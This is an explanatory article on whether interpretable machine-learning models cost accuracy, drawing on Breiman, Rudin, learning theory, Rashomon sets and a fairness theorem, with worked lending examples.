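# Does interpretability cost accuracy? The trade-off debate in interactive and human-centred machine learning

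## What interpretability is, and how it came to be set against accuracy

In machine learning, interpretability is how well people can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. A model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and then applies to new cases. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, while others combine thousands of parts, too many for anyone to read through. Researchers have disagreed for at least twenty-five years about whether choosing a readable model means accepting worse predictions.

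A bank deciding which loan applicants will repay could use a ten-line risk score. It would add points for things like each missed payment in the past year or a short employment history, and refuse applicants whose total is above a certain limit. A loan officer can work out this score by hand. The bank could instead use a boosted ensemble of a thousand decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Boosting builds the trees one after another, each focusing on the cases the earlier ones got wrong, and then combines their outputs. Nobody can follow how a thousand trees together produce a prediction, even if each tree is small enough for anyone to follow.

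The ten-line score is an interpretable model because its makers restricted its form so that people could understand it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and the best-known advocate of such models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist, because the useful restriction differs from field to field. For a table of loan records, it may be a limit on the number of terms, or a guarantee that the predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. A limit on the number of terms is useless for photographs because, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a classifier that used only a few pixels would give people no insight.

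The ensemble is a black box. Rudin uses that term for a function that is too complicated for any human to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The ten-line score would therefore also be a black box to applicants if the bank refused to publish it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is proprietary.

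The bank might instead keep the ensemble unchanged and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the ensemble's outputs. The explanation might be that applicants who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan.

Interactive machine learning can produce either kind of model. In the usual workflow, specialists train a model, show it to people who know the subject, take notes, and then leave to revise it. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a project in which practitioners grouped protein structures, heard the biochemists' complaints ("this cluster is too small") and recomputed everything before the next meeting. In interactive machine learning, the model changes as soon as the user acts, and each change is small and affects one aspect of the model. A loan officer might strike out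 a line of the score and immediately see which applicants would now get a loan. Users do not always need a readable model for this. In Crayons, an early system that Fails and Olsen presented in 2003, people with no training in machine learning painted over parts of an image to mark foreground and background, and the computer redrew its division of the image after each stroke. They corrected mistakes they saw in the output without looking inside the model.

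### Accuracy, fidelity and joint accuracy

People debating the trade-off often confuse quantities that can change in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank tests both models on 1,000 past applicants whose records it kept out of the training data. The ensemble predicts 880 outcomes correctly and the score predicts 870, so their predictive accuracies are 88% and 87%. If nobody can build a better model of either kind, requiring an interpretable model lowers the best achievable accuracy on this task by one percentage point.

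The bank now fits a small tree to the ensemble's outputs to explain them, and the tree agrees with the ensemble on 900 of the 1,000 applicants. That 90% is the tree's fidelity, which only loosely limits how often the tree is right about the applicants. Because there are only two possible outcomes, one of the two models is wrong whenever they disagree. If all 100 disagreements fall among the ensemble's 120 mistakes, the tree is right 980 times, but if they all fall among its correct predictions, the tree is right 780 times. The tree may also use different information from the ensemble, even when their outputs agree. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation starts from this imperfect agreement. She argues that an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time gives people no grounds to trust it or the black box it explains.

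Joint accuracy is how often a person who sees the model's output reaches the right decision. Suppose the loan officer overrules 60 of the ensemble's predictions without knowing what they were based on, and 40 of them were correct. The bank ends up with 860 right decisions. With the ten-line score, she can see that it leaves out factors such as a recent inheritance. She again overrules 60 predictions, but this time 45 of them were wrong, and the total rises to 900. The model with lower predictive accuracy has led to better decisions. Other invented numbers would give the opposite result, since a readable model might also lead her to overrule correct predictions. Only experiments with people can show which happens.

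### Interpretability as a goal of its own

A chess project from the 1980s shows that a system can give correct answers without helping people understand them. The British artificial-intelligence researcher Donald Michie was studying the endgame of king and two bishops against king and queen. It has about a hundred million positions, few enough for a computer to work out every one. The resulting database records whether each position is won, how many moves the win takes and which move is best. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that they sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments stay private. The database contained all the answers but no concepts that a player could learn from. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted machines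 to supply the concepts as well. They had noticed that clients of advisory software demanded explanations with their answers, and they thought it dangerous to automate work such as air-traffic control with rules that only a computer could read.

In the same year, Michie proposed three criteria for judging machine learning, as Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state in symbols what it has learned. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied the same data by themselves. A boosted ensemble can meet the weak criterion, and a learned ten-line score comes close to the strong one. To test the score against the ultra-strong criterion,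 the bank would have to check whether loan officers who had studied it judged applicants better than colleagues who had only read the old files.

Michie treated predictive accuracy and comprehensibility as separate axes, so his scheme allowed for a system that does well on both. According to Muggleton and colleagues, the definitions of machine learning used in the 1990s kept only accuracy because it was easy to measure, unlike comprehensibility, and this favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. They knew of no documented attempt to apply Michie's ultra-strong criterion before their own, thirty years after he proposed it.

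Bratko reports in *Machine Learning* that when machine learning was applied in difficult domains, users often had hardly any interest in predictive accuracy. They read the learned description for new ideas about their field, not to make predictions.

A lender wants more from a score than predictions. It also has to know whether the score treats some group unfairly, whether it will still work in a recession, and whether the data were entered correctly. A training algorithm minimises the error that its designers define, so anything they leave out of that definition has no influence on the result. Interpretability matters most when the objective is incomplete in this way, because a person then has to look for what is missing. COMPAS, for example, does not account for how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to consider that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not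 know this, and a published formula would make the omission easy to see.

By the same reasoning, some uses don't require an interpretable model. Rudin and colleagues list advertising, where little is at stake, and software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a person can check and redraw the outline. They also reject the common claim that interpretable models create trust, since seeing how a model works may give people good reason to distrust it.

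### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman, a statistician who had helped invent decision trees and random forests, wrote the classic statement of the trade-off. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. He estimated that 98% assumed a form for the process behind the data, usually a simple equation, and then fitted it. The other 2% treated that process as unknown and judged an algorithm by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman belonged to this minority and thought the majority was doing harm.

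He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which grow perhaps a hundred trees with some randomness in each and combine their predictions by vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He named this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the medieval philosopher whose razor favours simple accounts, and wrote that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods". His evidence was a comparison on ten data sets, five of which are shown here.

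| Data set | Error of a single tree (%) | Error of a forest (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 1.1 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 |

The forest was more accurate every time, but its margin on digits was ten times its margin on diabetes. The only interpretable method in the comparison was CART, a tree-growing method that Breiman and colleagues had published in 1984. The figures show how much accuracy people gave up by using that kind of tree, but they cannot show whether another readable model would have closed the gap. Brad Efron, one of the statisticians who replied in the same journal issue, warned that researchers easily put less effort into "the dull old standard" than into an exciting new method.

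Breiman advised getting the most accurate model first and then trying to find out why it works. He argued that a model that predicts badly also misinforms, and illustrated this with records of 155 hepatitis patients. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which doctors were used to reading, had an error of 17.4%, and a random forest 12.3%. The forest also singled out two measurements that the regression had not ranked as important. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%, so doctors who trusted the regression would have been misled about which measurements mattered.

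Another reply came from the loan business. Bruce Hoadley worked at Fair, Isaac, which had sold credit scores since the 1960s to clients who insisted on readable ones. He described a points table he called the Fat Scorecard, which used 27 characteristics of the borrower where a typical scorecard used about 15. On the test sample it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. It also beat a thinner, more traditional scorecard, both on that sample and on others taken one, two and three years later. In this one case, adding up points did not reduce accuracy, but keeping the table short did. This is an anecdote from a firm that sold scorecards, and a table with 162 separate weights is much longer than ten lines.

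Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac was an exception. He wrote that in credit rating accuracy came first and interpretability could be "finessed". He had met a money manager who predicted stocks with large neural networks, fitted simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs, and showed the trees to his clients to keep them happy. The trees were post-hoc explanations, although that term became common only some years later.

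D. R. Cox, who disagreed most with Breiman, thought the choice between a black box and a model of the underlying process had to depend on the context. He accepted a purely empirical method for short-term flood forecasts, where the future resembles the data, but he wanted some understanding of the process when predicting what would happen under quite different conditions.

### The DARPA chart

Fifteen years later the trade-off became a premise of public research funding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency, described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The agency wrote that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning (neural networks with many layers), are often the least explainable, while decision trees are easier to explain but less accurate. A chart arranged learning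 techniques along axes of accuracy and explainability.

Rudin, who reprinted the chart to criticize it, notes that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on any data set. She doubts that a fair experiment could produce such a chart, since the experiment would have to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Anyone can also produce a smooth trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it performs worse, but people don't work on real problems that way.

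DARPA's own argument was mostly historical. Early expert systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, but they were expensive to build and broke down in messy situations. The learned models that later succeeded were opaque. This history is accurate, but it compares rules that experts wrote by hand with models that computers learned from data. It leaves out models like the ten-line score, which a computer learns from data within limits that people set. DARPA did offer to fund research on such models, though it said their performance might be "less than optimal".

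### Rudin's reply

Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, meaning that an interpretable model is not "necessarily" less accurate. Her main claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table in which each column (age, income, missed payments) is informative by itself. On such data, after some preparation, she finds that complex methods often do no better than simple ones. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she gave loan decisions as an example. She said the records are too noisy to support a complicated model, and that she and her collaborators have since proved theorems to that effect.

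Rudin's argument is harder to make for images, sound and text, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and colleagues grant that neural networks currently have the advantage there. They maintain that researchers can build interpretable networks without losing accuracy, but that the definition of interpretability changes for such data. A network that shows which familiar pictures a new one resembles is much less transparent than a score that an officer can add up, so even with no loss of accuracy, it would give people less understanding.

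Another condition is whether the data stays fixed, as it usually does in benchmarks. In practice, analysts notice something odd in a result, repair the data and train again, and Rudin argues that a readable model makes each round more productive. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using cable records going back to the 1890s and barely intelligible repair tickets. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when power engineers read the simple models and pointed out problems in the models and the data. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models built this way.

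This is strong evidence that reading a model can improve a project. It is weaker evidence that the final model should be readable, because a black box might have gained just as much from the repaired data, and Rudin does not report testing this separately. An analyst could also use a readable model to clean up the records and then train an ensemble on them. Rudin allows that black boxes are useful during a project for finding out what level of accuracy is possible.

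Rudin and colleagues also make a concession that people who quote the word "myth" tend to omit. They write that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, "particularly for extremely small models". Their general recipe for training even contains a dial for it. Over all models *f* of the chosen kind, the computer minimises

average error of *f* on the training data + *C* × (interpretability penalty of *f*),

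where the penalty might be the number of lines in a score. As *C* goes up, the score gets shorter, and its fit to the training data can only stay the same or get worse. Its accuracy on new applicants may fall, hold steady or improve. If "interpretable" means "as short as possible", a trade-off is therefore nearly certain at the far end of the dial. Rudin's answer is that interpretability and shortness are different things, and that people rarely need the shortest model.

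### What the evidence has to decide

The dispute continues. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe one camp that sees an inverse relationship between accuracy and explainability and another that considers it uncommon in practice. Read literally, the best-known statements hardly conflict. Breiman wrote "generally" and DARPA wrote "often", while Rudin denied only that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. They disagree about how often interpretability reduces accuracy, by how much, and what a bank should assume before it has measured anything. Rudin thinks that wrongly assuming a trade-off is itself harmful, because researchers who expect to lose accuracy never try to build the interpretable model.

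If the trade-off is general, interpretable models should be less accurate than other models on tables, images and text alike, even when researchers put equal work into both. If the trade-off is negligible, equal work should nearly close the gap, and interpretable models should be more accurate wherever people use what they read in them to correct the model or its data. Or the answer may depend on the task, as Cox suspected of statistical models in general. It would then depend on the measure and the user as well. For example, a bank that chose the ten-line score could lose a point of predictive accuracy and still make better decisions with one loan officer, and worse ones with another.

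## When a restriction on a model's form costs accuracy, and when it costs nothing

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model fitted to a sample will predict new cases, can explain how a readable model is less accurate than a black box on one task and more accurate on another. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) applied it to the trade-off in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* without first defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can judge whether each model a learner might produce is interpretable. Let *H* be the set of all these models and *I* the subset judged interpretable. Unrestricted training searches *H* for the model with the fewest errors on the training data. Requiring interpretability restricts the same search to *I*.

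The judgement can depend on the task, the reader or anything else except the training data. If *H* contains decision trees of every size, *I* might contain those that apply at most four tests to any applicant. If *H* contains neural networks, *I* might contain only those with no hidden layer, which are plain weighted sums. How a model is written also matters, because two formulas can make identical predictions and still differ in how easy they are to read.

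### Three sources of error

The error of a trained model on new cases has three parts:

error = unavoidable error + approximation error + estimation error.

Unavoidable error remains even for a perfect predictor, because two applicants with identical records can behave differently. Approximation error is the gap between that perfect predictor and the best model in the permitted set. Estimation error is the gap between that best model and the one training produces, and it arises because the training data are only a sample. Dziugaite and colleagues count unavoidable error as part of approximation error, but separating the two is helpful when the data are noisy.

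Restricting a model's form does not affect unavoidable error. It can raise approximation error but cannot lower it, since every model in *I* is also in *H*. It often lowers estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training data by chance. The restriction therefore reduces accuracy when approximation error rises by more than estimation error falls, and the interpretable model is more accurate when estimation error falls by more.

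How much estimation error to expect depends on the amount of data and on the capacity of the set. The usual measure of capacity for yes-or-no predictions is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number *d* of cases for which the set contains a model matching every possible assignment of labels. With *m* training examples, the estimation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

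√((*d* + log(1/δ)) / *m*).

Four times as much data thus halves the bound.

The bank from the previous section had an ensemble that was wrong on 12% of applicants and a ten-line score that was wrong on 13%. Suppose 10 points of each error rate are unavoidable, the score's other 3 points are 2.5 of approximation error and 0.5 of estimation error, and the ensemble's other 2 points are all estimation error. If estimation error halves whenever the data quadruple, the comparison changes with the number of past loans.

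| Training data | Error of the score (%) | Error of the ensemble (%) | Accuracy lost by choosing the score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 13.5 | 14.0 | −0.5 |
| As before | 13.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Four times as much | 12.75 | 11.0 | 1.75 |
| Unlimited | 12.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

A small lender and a large one could each run a fair test and reach opposite conclusions about the trade-off because they have different amounts of data. With unlimited data, only the difference in approximation error remains. This difference is the accuracy lost to interpretability in the strict sense, and it equals the accuracy of the best unrestricted model minus that of the best interpretable one. It can be zero but never negative. When an interpretable model is more accurate in practice, it is because there was too little training data to find the best unrestricted model.

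Restricting *H* to interpretable models can sometimes raise estimation error, which is an exception to the capacity argument. If *H* contains a model with almost no error, estimation error can shrink in proportion to *d*/*m* instead of its square root. Ignoring constants, a set with capacity 100 and 10,000 examples then has an estimation error of about 1%. A restricted set with capacity 25 but no near-perfect model has the slower rate, and its estimation error is about 5%. Its approximation error is higher too. This is more likely on clean tasks, where a nearly perfect model can exist, than on loans.

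The VC bound also holds for every distribution of data, so it is often pessimistic. A set of models with an enormous VC dimension may behave like a much smaller one on the data at hand, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the restriction then gains little. Nobody can predict an ensemble's estimation error from its size alone. Their framework also doesn't cover an analyst who looks at several trained models and keeps the one that makes sense, because *I* would then depend on the training data. They list this as an open problem, and it is normal in interactive machine learning, where users change a model after seeing what it learned.

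### The cost in computing

A restriction can make the best model harder to find without lowering the best achievable accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook case. Suppose a bank wants a rule of the form "refuse if *A* or *B* or *C*", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold, such as "missed a payment and has no savings". Suppose some rule of this form fits the data perfectly. The number of examples needed to learn it grows only in proportion to the number of features, *n*. Yet no algorithm can reliably find such a rule in time polynomial in *n* unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

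The problem becomes easy if the bank gives up the short form. By the distributive law of logic, "(*a* and *b*) or *c*" is the same as "(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*)". In the same way, the three-part rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "*u* or *v* or *w*". With 20 features and their negations, there are 40³ = 64,000 such conditions. A computer can start with the full list and strike out every condition that at least one applicant who should have been refused fails to meet. This takes polynomial time, but the resulting rule may have thousands of conditions, and the number of examples needed now grows with *n*³.

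Restricting the model to the short form adds no approximation error here, because we assume that some rule of that form fits the data perfectly. The restriction reduces the amount of data needed but takes more computing time. If the bank stops the search early, it gets a worse rule than the best one of that form, a shortfall that learning theorists call optimisation error. So when an experiment finds an interpretable model less accurate, the cause may be a weak search. The hardness result concerns the worst case and does not rule out fast searches on ordinary tables.

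### The price of interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) place models on a scale of interpretability instead of dividing them into interpretable and uninterpretable ones. The loss of accuracy is then a curve rather than a single number. They start from the premise that people usually read a model one piece at a time, going through a tree question by question and a linear formula coefficient by coefficient. They therefore describe each model as the end of a path that begins with an empty model and makes one small change per step.

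The simplest measure of a model's "interpretability loss" is the number of steps on the shortest path to it. For a linear formula that starts from zero, this is the number of features used, and for a tree it is the number of questions. For each permitted loss ℓ, a computer then looks for the model *m* with the lowest prediction error *c*(*m*):

minimise *c*(*m*) subject to *L*(*m*) ≤ ℓ.

The "price of interpretability" is the curve of these best models' errors plotted against ℓ. No model on the curve can be made more accurate without becoming less interpretable by the chosen measure.

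Two paths with the same number of steps can still differ in how well they explain a model. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of predicting a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated. The best formula is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, both on a standardised scale, and its mean squared error is 0.25. Introducing height first gives an error of 1.13 after one step. Introducing weight first gives a formula in which heavier children are younger, with an error of 4.74, more than twice that of the empty model. Both paths reach the same formula in two steps, but starting with weight is a poor way to explain it.

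Their fuller measure therefore adds up the errors of all the models along the path, multiplying the error at step *k* by γ^*k*, and selects the path with the smallest total. A very large γ again favours the fewest steps. A γ close to zero favours paths whose early steps are as accurate as possible, even if there are many steps. Someone has to choose γ, and different choices give different trade-off curves between accuracy and interpretability for the same data set.

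They applied this to test scores in Californian schools. The starting model used only the percentage of pupils who qualified for a reduced-price lunch and had a mean squared error of 0.122. Adding the district's average income changed nothing at first, but reducing the weight on lunches to allow for it lowered the error to 0.117. Adding the percentage of pupils still learning English lowered it to 0.099, and adding spending per pupil lowered it to 0.097. The best linear formula using all ten features had an error of 0.095, so the four-feature model was almost as accurate.

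That loss of accuracy is small, but it comes from replacing a long linear formula with a short one. The comparison includes no forest or neural network, so it cannot show how much accuracy a school authority would lose by refusing a black box. Bertsimas and colleagues also define error on the data used for fitting, where extra features never increase it. They did not test whether people find models with a lower interpretability loss easier to understand.

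### A worked example

How much accuracy a model loses when its form is restricted depends largely on whether the restriction suits the task. For example, suppose two switches, one at each end of a hallway, control a lamp. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions and off otherwise. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, and an observer records the lamp's state wrongly with probability *p*. The task is to predict the observer's record from the switch positions.

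An additive model gives each feature its own contribution, adds the contributions together and predicts "on" if the total exceeds a threshold. No such model can get all four combinations right. The totals for up–down and down–up would both have to exceed the threshold, while those for up–up and down–down would both have to stay at or below it. The first two totals would therefore add up to more than twice the threshold, and the last two to at most twice the threshold. This is impossible because both pairs contain the same four contributions and so have the same sum. An additive model can get three combinations right, for example by predicting "on" unless both switches are down.

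On those three combinations it is wrong with probability *p*, and on the remaining one with probability 1 − *p*. Its error is

0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* + 0.25(1 − 2*p*).

The *p* is unavoidable error and the rest is approximation error. The best additive classifier is wrong 30% of the time when *p* = 0.1 and 45% of the time when *p* = 0.4, compared with minimum error rates of 10% and 40%. The restriction therefore loses 20 points of accuracy in the first case and 5 in the second, although the lamp works the same way in both. If half the records were wrong, the loss would be zero because no model could do better than guessing.

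A tree that splits on one switch and then the other has a separate answer for every combination, so it loses no accuracy at any level of noise. The additive model would also lose none if it had one extra term for the pair of switches. All three models are small enough to read at a glance, so the additive model loses 20 points because it lacks that term, not because it is interpretable.

An algorithm could still fail to find the tree. Many tree-growing methods choose one question at a time, picking whichever most improves the predictions immediately. Asking about a single switch doesn't improve them, because the lamp is on half the time whichever way that switch points. A method that stops when no question helps would never reach the second question.

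These figures assume unlimited data. If the learner instead has only 20 records, five for each combination of switches, the tree predicts the majority outcome for each combination. The additive model does the same unless the four majorities form a pattern it cannot represent, in which case it predicts the minority outcome for the combination with the narrowest majority. The average errors over all possible samples are as follows.

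| Wrong records | Training data | Error of the tree (%) | Error of the additive model (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unlimited | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 records | 11 | 30 | 19 |
| 40% | Unlimited | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 40% | 20 records | 46 | 47 | 1 |

When records are few and noisy, the tree usually learns at least one wrong answer, so its ability to represent the truth hardly helps. Noise reduced the accuracy lost by restricting the model to an additive form, both by shrinking the additive model's approximation error and by making the tree's advantage harder to learn.

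### Rashomon sets

In the lamp example we can list every classifier and see which are good. With a real dataset, nobody knows in advance whether an accurate simple model exists, and searching for one can take a long time. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) looked for a way to tell before searching. They built on Breiman's observation that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime.

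The Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the data is within a margin θ of the best. If *F* is the class of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) the error of model *f*, and *f*\* the model with the lowest error, then

Rashomon set = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }.

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of *F*, so it measures the share of all models that are nearly as good as the best. For the lamp there are 16 possible classifiers, since a classifier can give either answer for each of the four combinations. If θ is 5 points and 10% of the records are wrong, only the correct classifier qualifies, and the ratio is 1/16. If 40% are wrong, the four classifiers with a single mistake also qualify, because their error is 45%, compared with 40% for the correct one. The ratio rises to 5/16, and the four additional classifiers are all additive.

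If good models are common, a simple one is more likely to be among them. Semenova and colleagues first work this out for an artificial case in which the simple class is a random selection from a complex class of 100,000 models. Suppose 1% of the complex models are good. The chance that 526 random picks include no good model is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent, so a simple class of that size almost certainly contains one. If 5% are good, 104 picks are enough, and if 0.1% are good, 5,156 are needed. A simple class that contains a good model also has low estimation error, so the error the bank measures for its best simple model will be close to the true error of the best complex one.

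Real simple classes are not random selections. All the short scores might lie in a corner of the larger class where no good models are, and then even a huge Rashomon set would contain none of them. The theorem for realistic classes therefore needs two conditions:

- Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much their predictions differ.
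- The loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions changes its loss by at most a fixed multiple *K* of the distance.

Under these conditions, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls, of a size set by δ, that fit inside it, because each ball contains a simple model. A larger set has room for more balls.

If the best complex model has a simple neighbour within δ, smoothness alone keeps the neighbour's loss within *K*δ of the best, even if there are few good models. With a large Rashomon set, there are many simple models to choose from, so a bank could pick one that also meets another requirement, such as a predicted risk that never falls as missed payments rise. It is hard to know whether simple models lie close to the good complex ones, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are difficult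 to verify in practice.

They looked for indirect evidence in 38 public classification data sets, almost all tabular. They trained five standard methods on each, including logistic regression, single trees, random forests and boosted trees. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with θ set at 5 points. Even the ratios they call large are only around 10⁻³⁷ percent, because there are so many possible trees. Wherever the ratio was large by this standard, the five methods had accuracies within about 5 points of each other and did about as well on new data as on the training data.

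This suggests a quick check. A bank can run several standard methods, and if they perform alike, a search for an interpretable model is probably worth the computing time. The check is not conclusive, since the methods also performed alike on some data sets where the ratio was small. A tolerance of five points is also generous when the dispute is often about one or two. By that standard, Breiman's single tree and his forest performed alike on the breast cancer data, although the forest made half as many mistakes.

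Semenova and colleagues also measured how training error and the Rashomon ratio change as trees deepen from one level to seven. At first the error falls while the ratio stays about the same or grows. After a certain depth, the error hardly improves and the ratio falls sharply. Plotting one against the other gives a curve shaped like the Greek letter Γ, and every data set showed at least part of it. Semenova and colleagues suggest choosing the depth at the corner, where the model is already accurate and good alternatives are still relatively common. A bank that insists on a shallower tree will usually get a less accurate model.

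### Why noisy data favour simple models

The 2019 work did not explain why large Rashomon sets are so common. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise in the labels is a main cause. Whether someone repays a loan or commits another crime, for example, depends partly on unrecorded events, such as finding a new job. The researchers support their four-step argument with proofs and experiments.

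*Noise makes errors more variable.* A model that is wrong with probability *e* on each case has an error variance of *e*(1 − *e*), which grows as *e* approaches one half. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. If someone flips a random 20% of the labels, the model is wrong on 26%, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. On a sample of 100 applicants, the measured error would typically differ from the true error by 3 percentage points before the flips and by more than 4 after. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises both for random flips and for noise that affects some kinds of people more than others.

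*More variable errors make training results less reliable.* The theorem gives an upper limit on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error. Part of that limit grows with the square root of the variance, so noise raises it. The lamp example shows how the actual gap can grow too, although a higher limit does not prove that it will. With 20 records, the tree's estimation error was below 1 point when 10% of the records were wrong and above 6 points when 40% were.

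*The analyst chooses a simpler class of models.* Anyone who tests models on held-out data will notice the gap and reduce the complexity. Semenova and colleagues simulated this behaviour by adding noise to four real data sets and choosing the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. The best depth fell as the noise increased, as did the best number of trees in boosted models.

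*A simpler class contains a larger share of good models.* When trees get one level deeper, the number of bad trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. The proof covers complete trees on yes-or-no features and has three conditions. The number of features must not be too large for the depth. Each leaf of every tree in the Rashomon set must classify more cases correctly than incorrectly, by a margin that depends on θ. There must also be enough uninformative features that a tree using only those would fall outside the set. Calculations on 19 data sets, with trees or with linear models of one to four variables, showed the same pattern.

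The analyst ends up with a class of models in which good ones are relatively common, and an even simpler model may be among them. But the Rashomon ratio in the last step compares each model only with the best one in its own class, so it would be 100% for shallow trees if they were all equally bad. The claim that simple models match complex ones therefore depends on the held-out test in the third step, which the analyst has to run on each new data set.

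Semenova and colleagues also studied the effect of noise when the analyst keeps the same class of models. They took 12 data sets, flipped up to a quarter of the labels at random, and counted all the good trees of up to four levels, repeating this 25 times for each amount of noise. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. They also proved that adding random noise to the features raises the Rashomon ratio in ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. For classifiers in general, they acknowledge that the evidence for the connection is mostly experimental.

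They conclude that it is a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in areas such as criminal justice and lending. The theory supports only the narrower claim that the expected advantage of a complex model shrinks as the labels become noisier. That advantage may still be worth having at any given level of noise, as the 5 points were for the lamp with unlimited data. What counts as noise also depends on which columns are in the table. If the bank starts recording whether borrowers have found new jobs, part of the noise becomes a pattern that a model can learn. The argument also gives no reason to expect that restricting a model's form will lose little accuracy on tasks with nearly clean labels, such as recognising printed digits.

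### A proof that simple rules are never the best available

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves a theorem that seems to contradict all this. It considers a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts the top ones. Each applicant has a true value, such as the chance of repaying a loan, which depends on a set of yes-or-no features. Each also belongs to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. Applicants with the same features have the same value whatever their group, but the better the features, the smaller the disadvantaged group's share of the applicants who have them.

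They call a rule simple if it sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the others, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. At least one cell must mix applicants with different true values. A small decision tree works like this, and so does a rule that drops some features. They judge a rule by its efficiency (the average value of the accepted applicants) and its equity (the share of accepted applicants from the disadvantaged group).

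They prove that for every simple rule, another rule does at least as well on both measures whatever fraction of applicants the bank accepts, and strictly better on both for some fraction. To prove this, they take a few applicants out of a mixed cell and rank them separately. These can be disadvantaged applicants who are better than their cell's average, or advantaged applicants who are worse.

The following example, with invented numbers, is modelled on one of theirs. Suppose applicants repay if they have both a steady job and savings, and almost never otherwise. There are two equally large groups. In the advantaged group, 90% have a steady job and 80% have savings; in the disadvantaged group, 10% and 20% do. The two features are independent within each group. If a bank looks only at jobs and lends to a tenth of all applicants, chosen at random from those with a job, 74% of its borrowers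 repay and 10% are from the disadvantaged group. Now suppose the bank lends first to disadvantaged applicants who have both a job and savings, and fills the remaining loans as before. These applicants are only 1% of the total, but the repayment rate rises to 76% and the disadvantaged share of borrowers to 17%.

The improved rule treats applicants with identical finances differently depending on their group, which may be illegal in lending. If the bank instead ranked everyone by both features and ignored the group, all its borrowers would repay, but only 3% of them would be disadvantaged. The theorem proves that some better rule exists, but not that a more complex model will be fairer or that the better rule will ignore group membership.

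A related theorem concerns rules that ignore group membership. If such a rule groups together applicants with different true values, a bank interested only in repayment can do better by adding group membership, but this always reduces equity. In the example, 80% of advantaged applicants with a job repay, compared with 20% of disadvantaged ones. A bank that cannot see savings therefore gains by preferring the advantaged group, while a bank that sees both jobs and savings gains nothing from knowing the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with laws that forbid employers to ask about criminal records. Agan and Starr found in a field experiment that racial gaps in employer callbacks grew after such laws took effect.

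The theorems are compatible with the Rashomon argument because the two start from different assumptions.

| | Rashomon argument | Inequity theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The true relationship | The learner estimates it from a limited, noisy sample | The decision-maker knows it exactly |
| Differences that count | Only those larger than a chosen margin θ | Any difference, however small |
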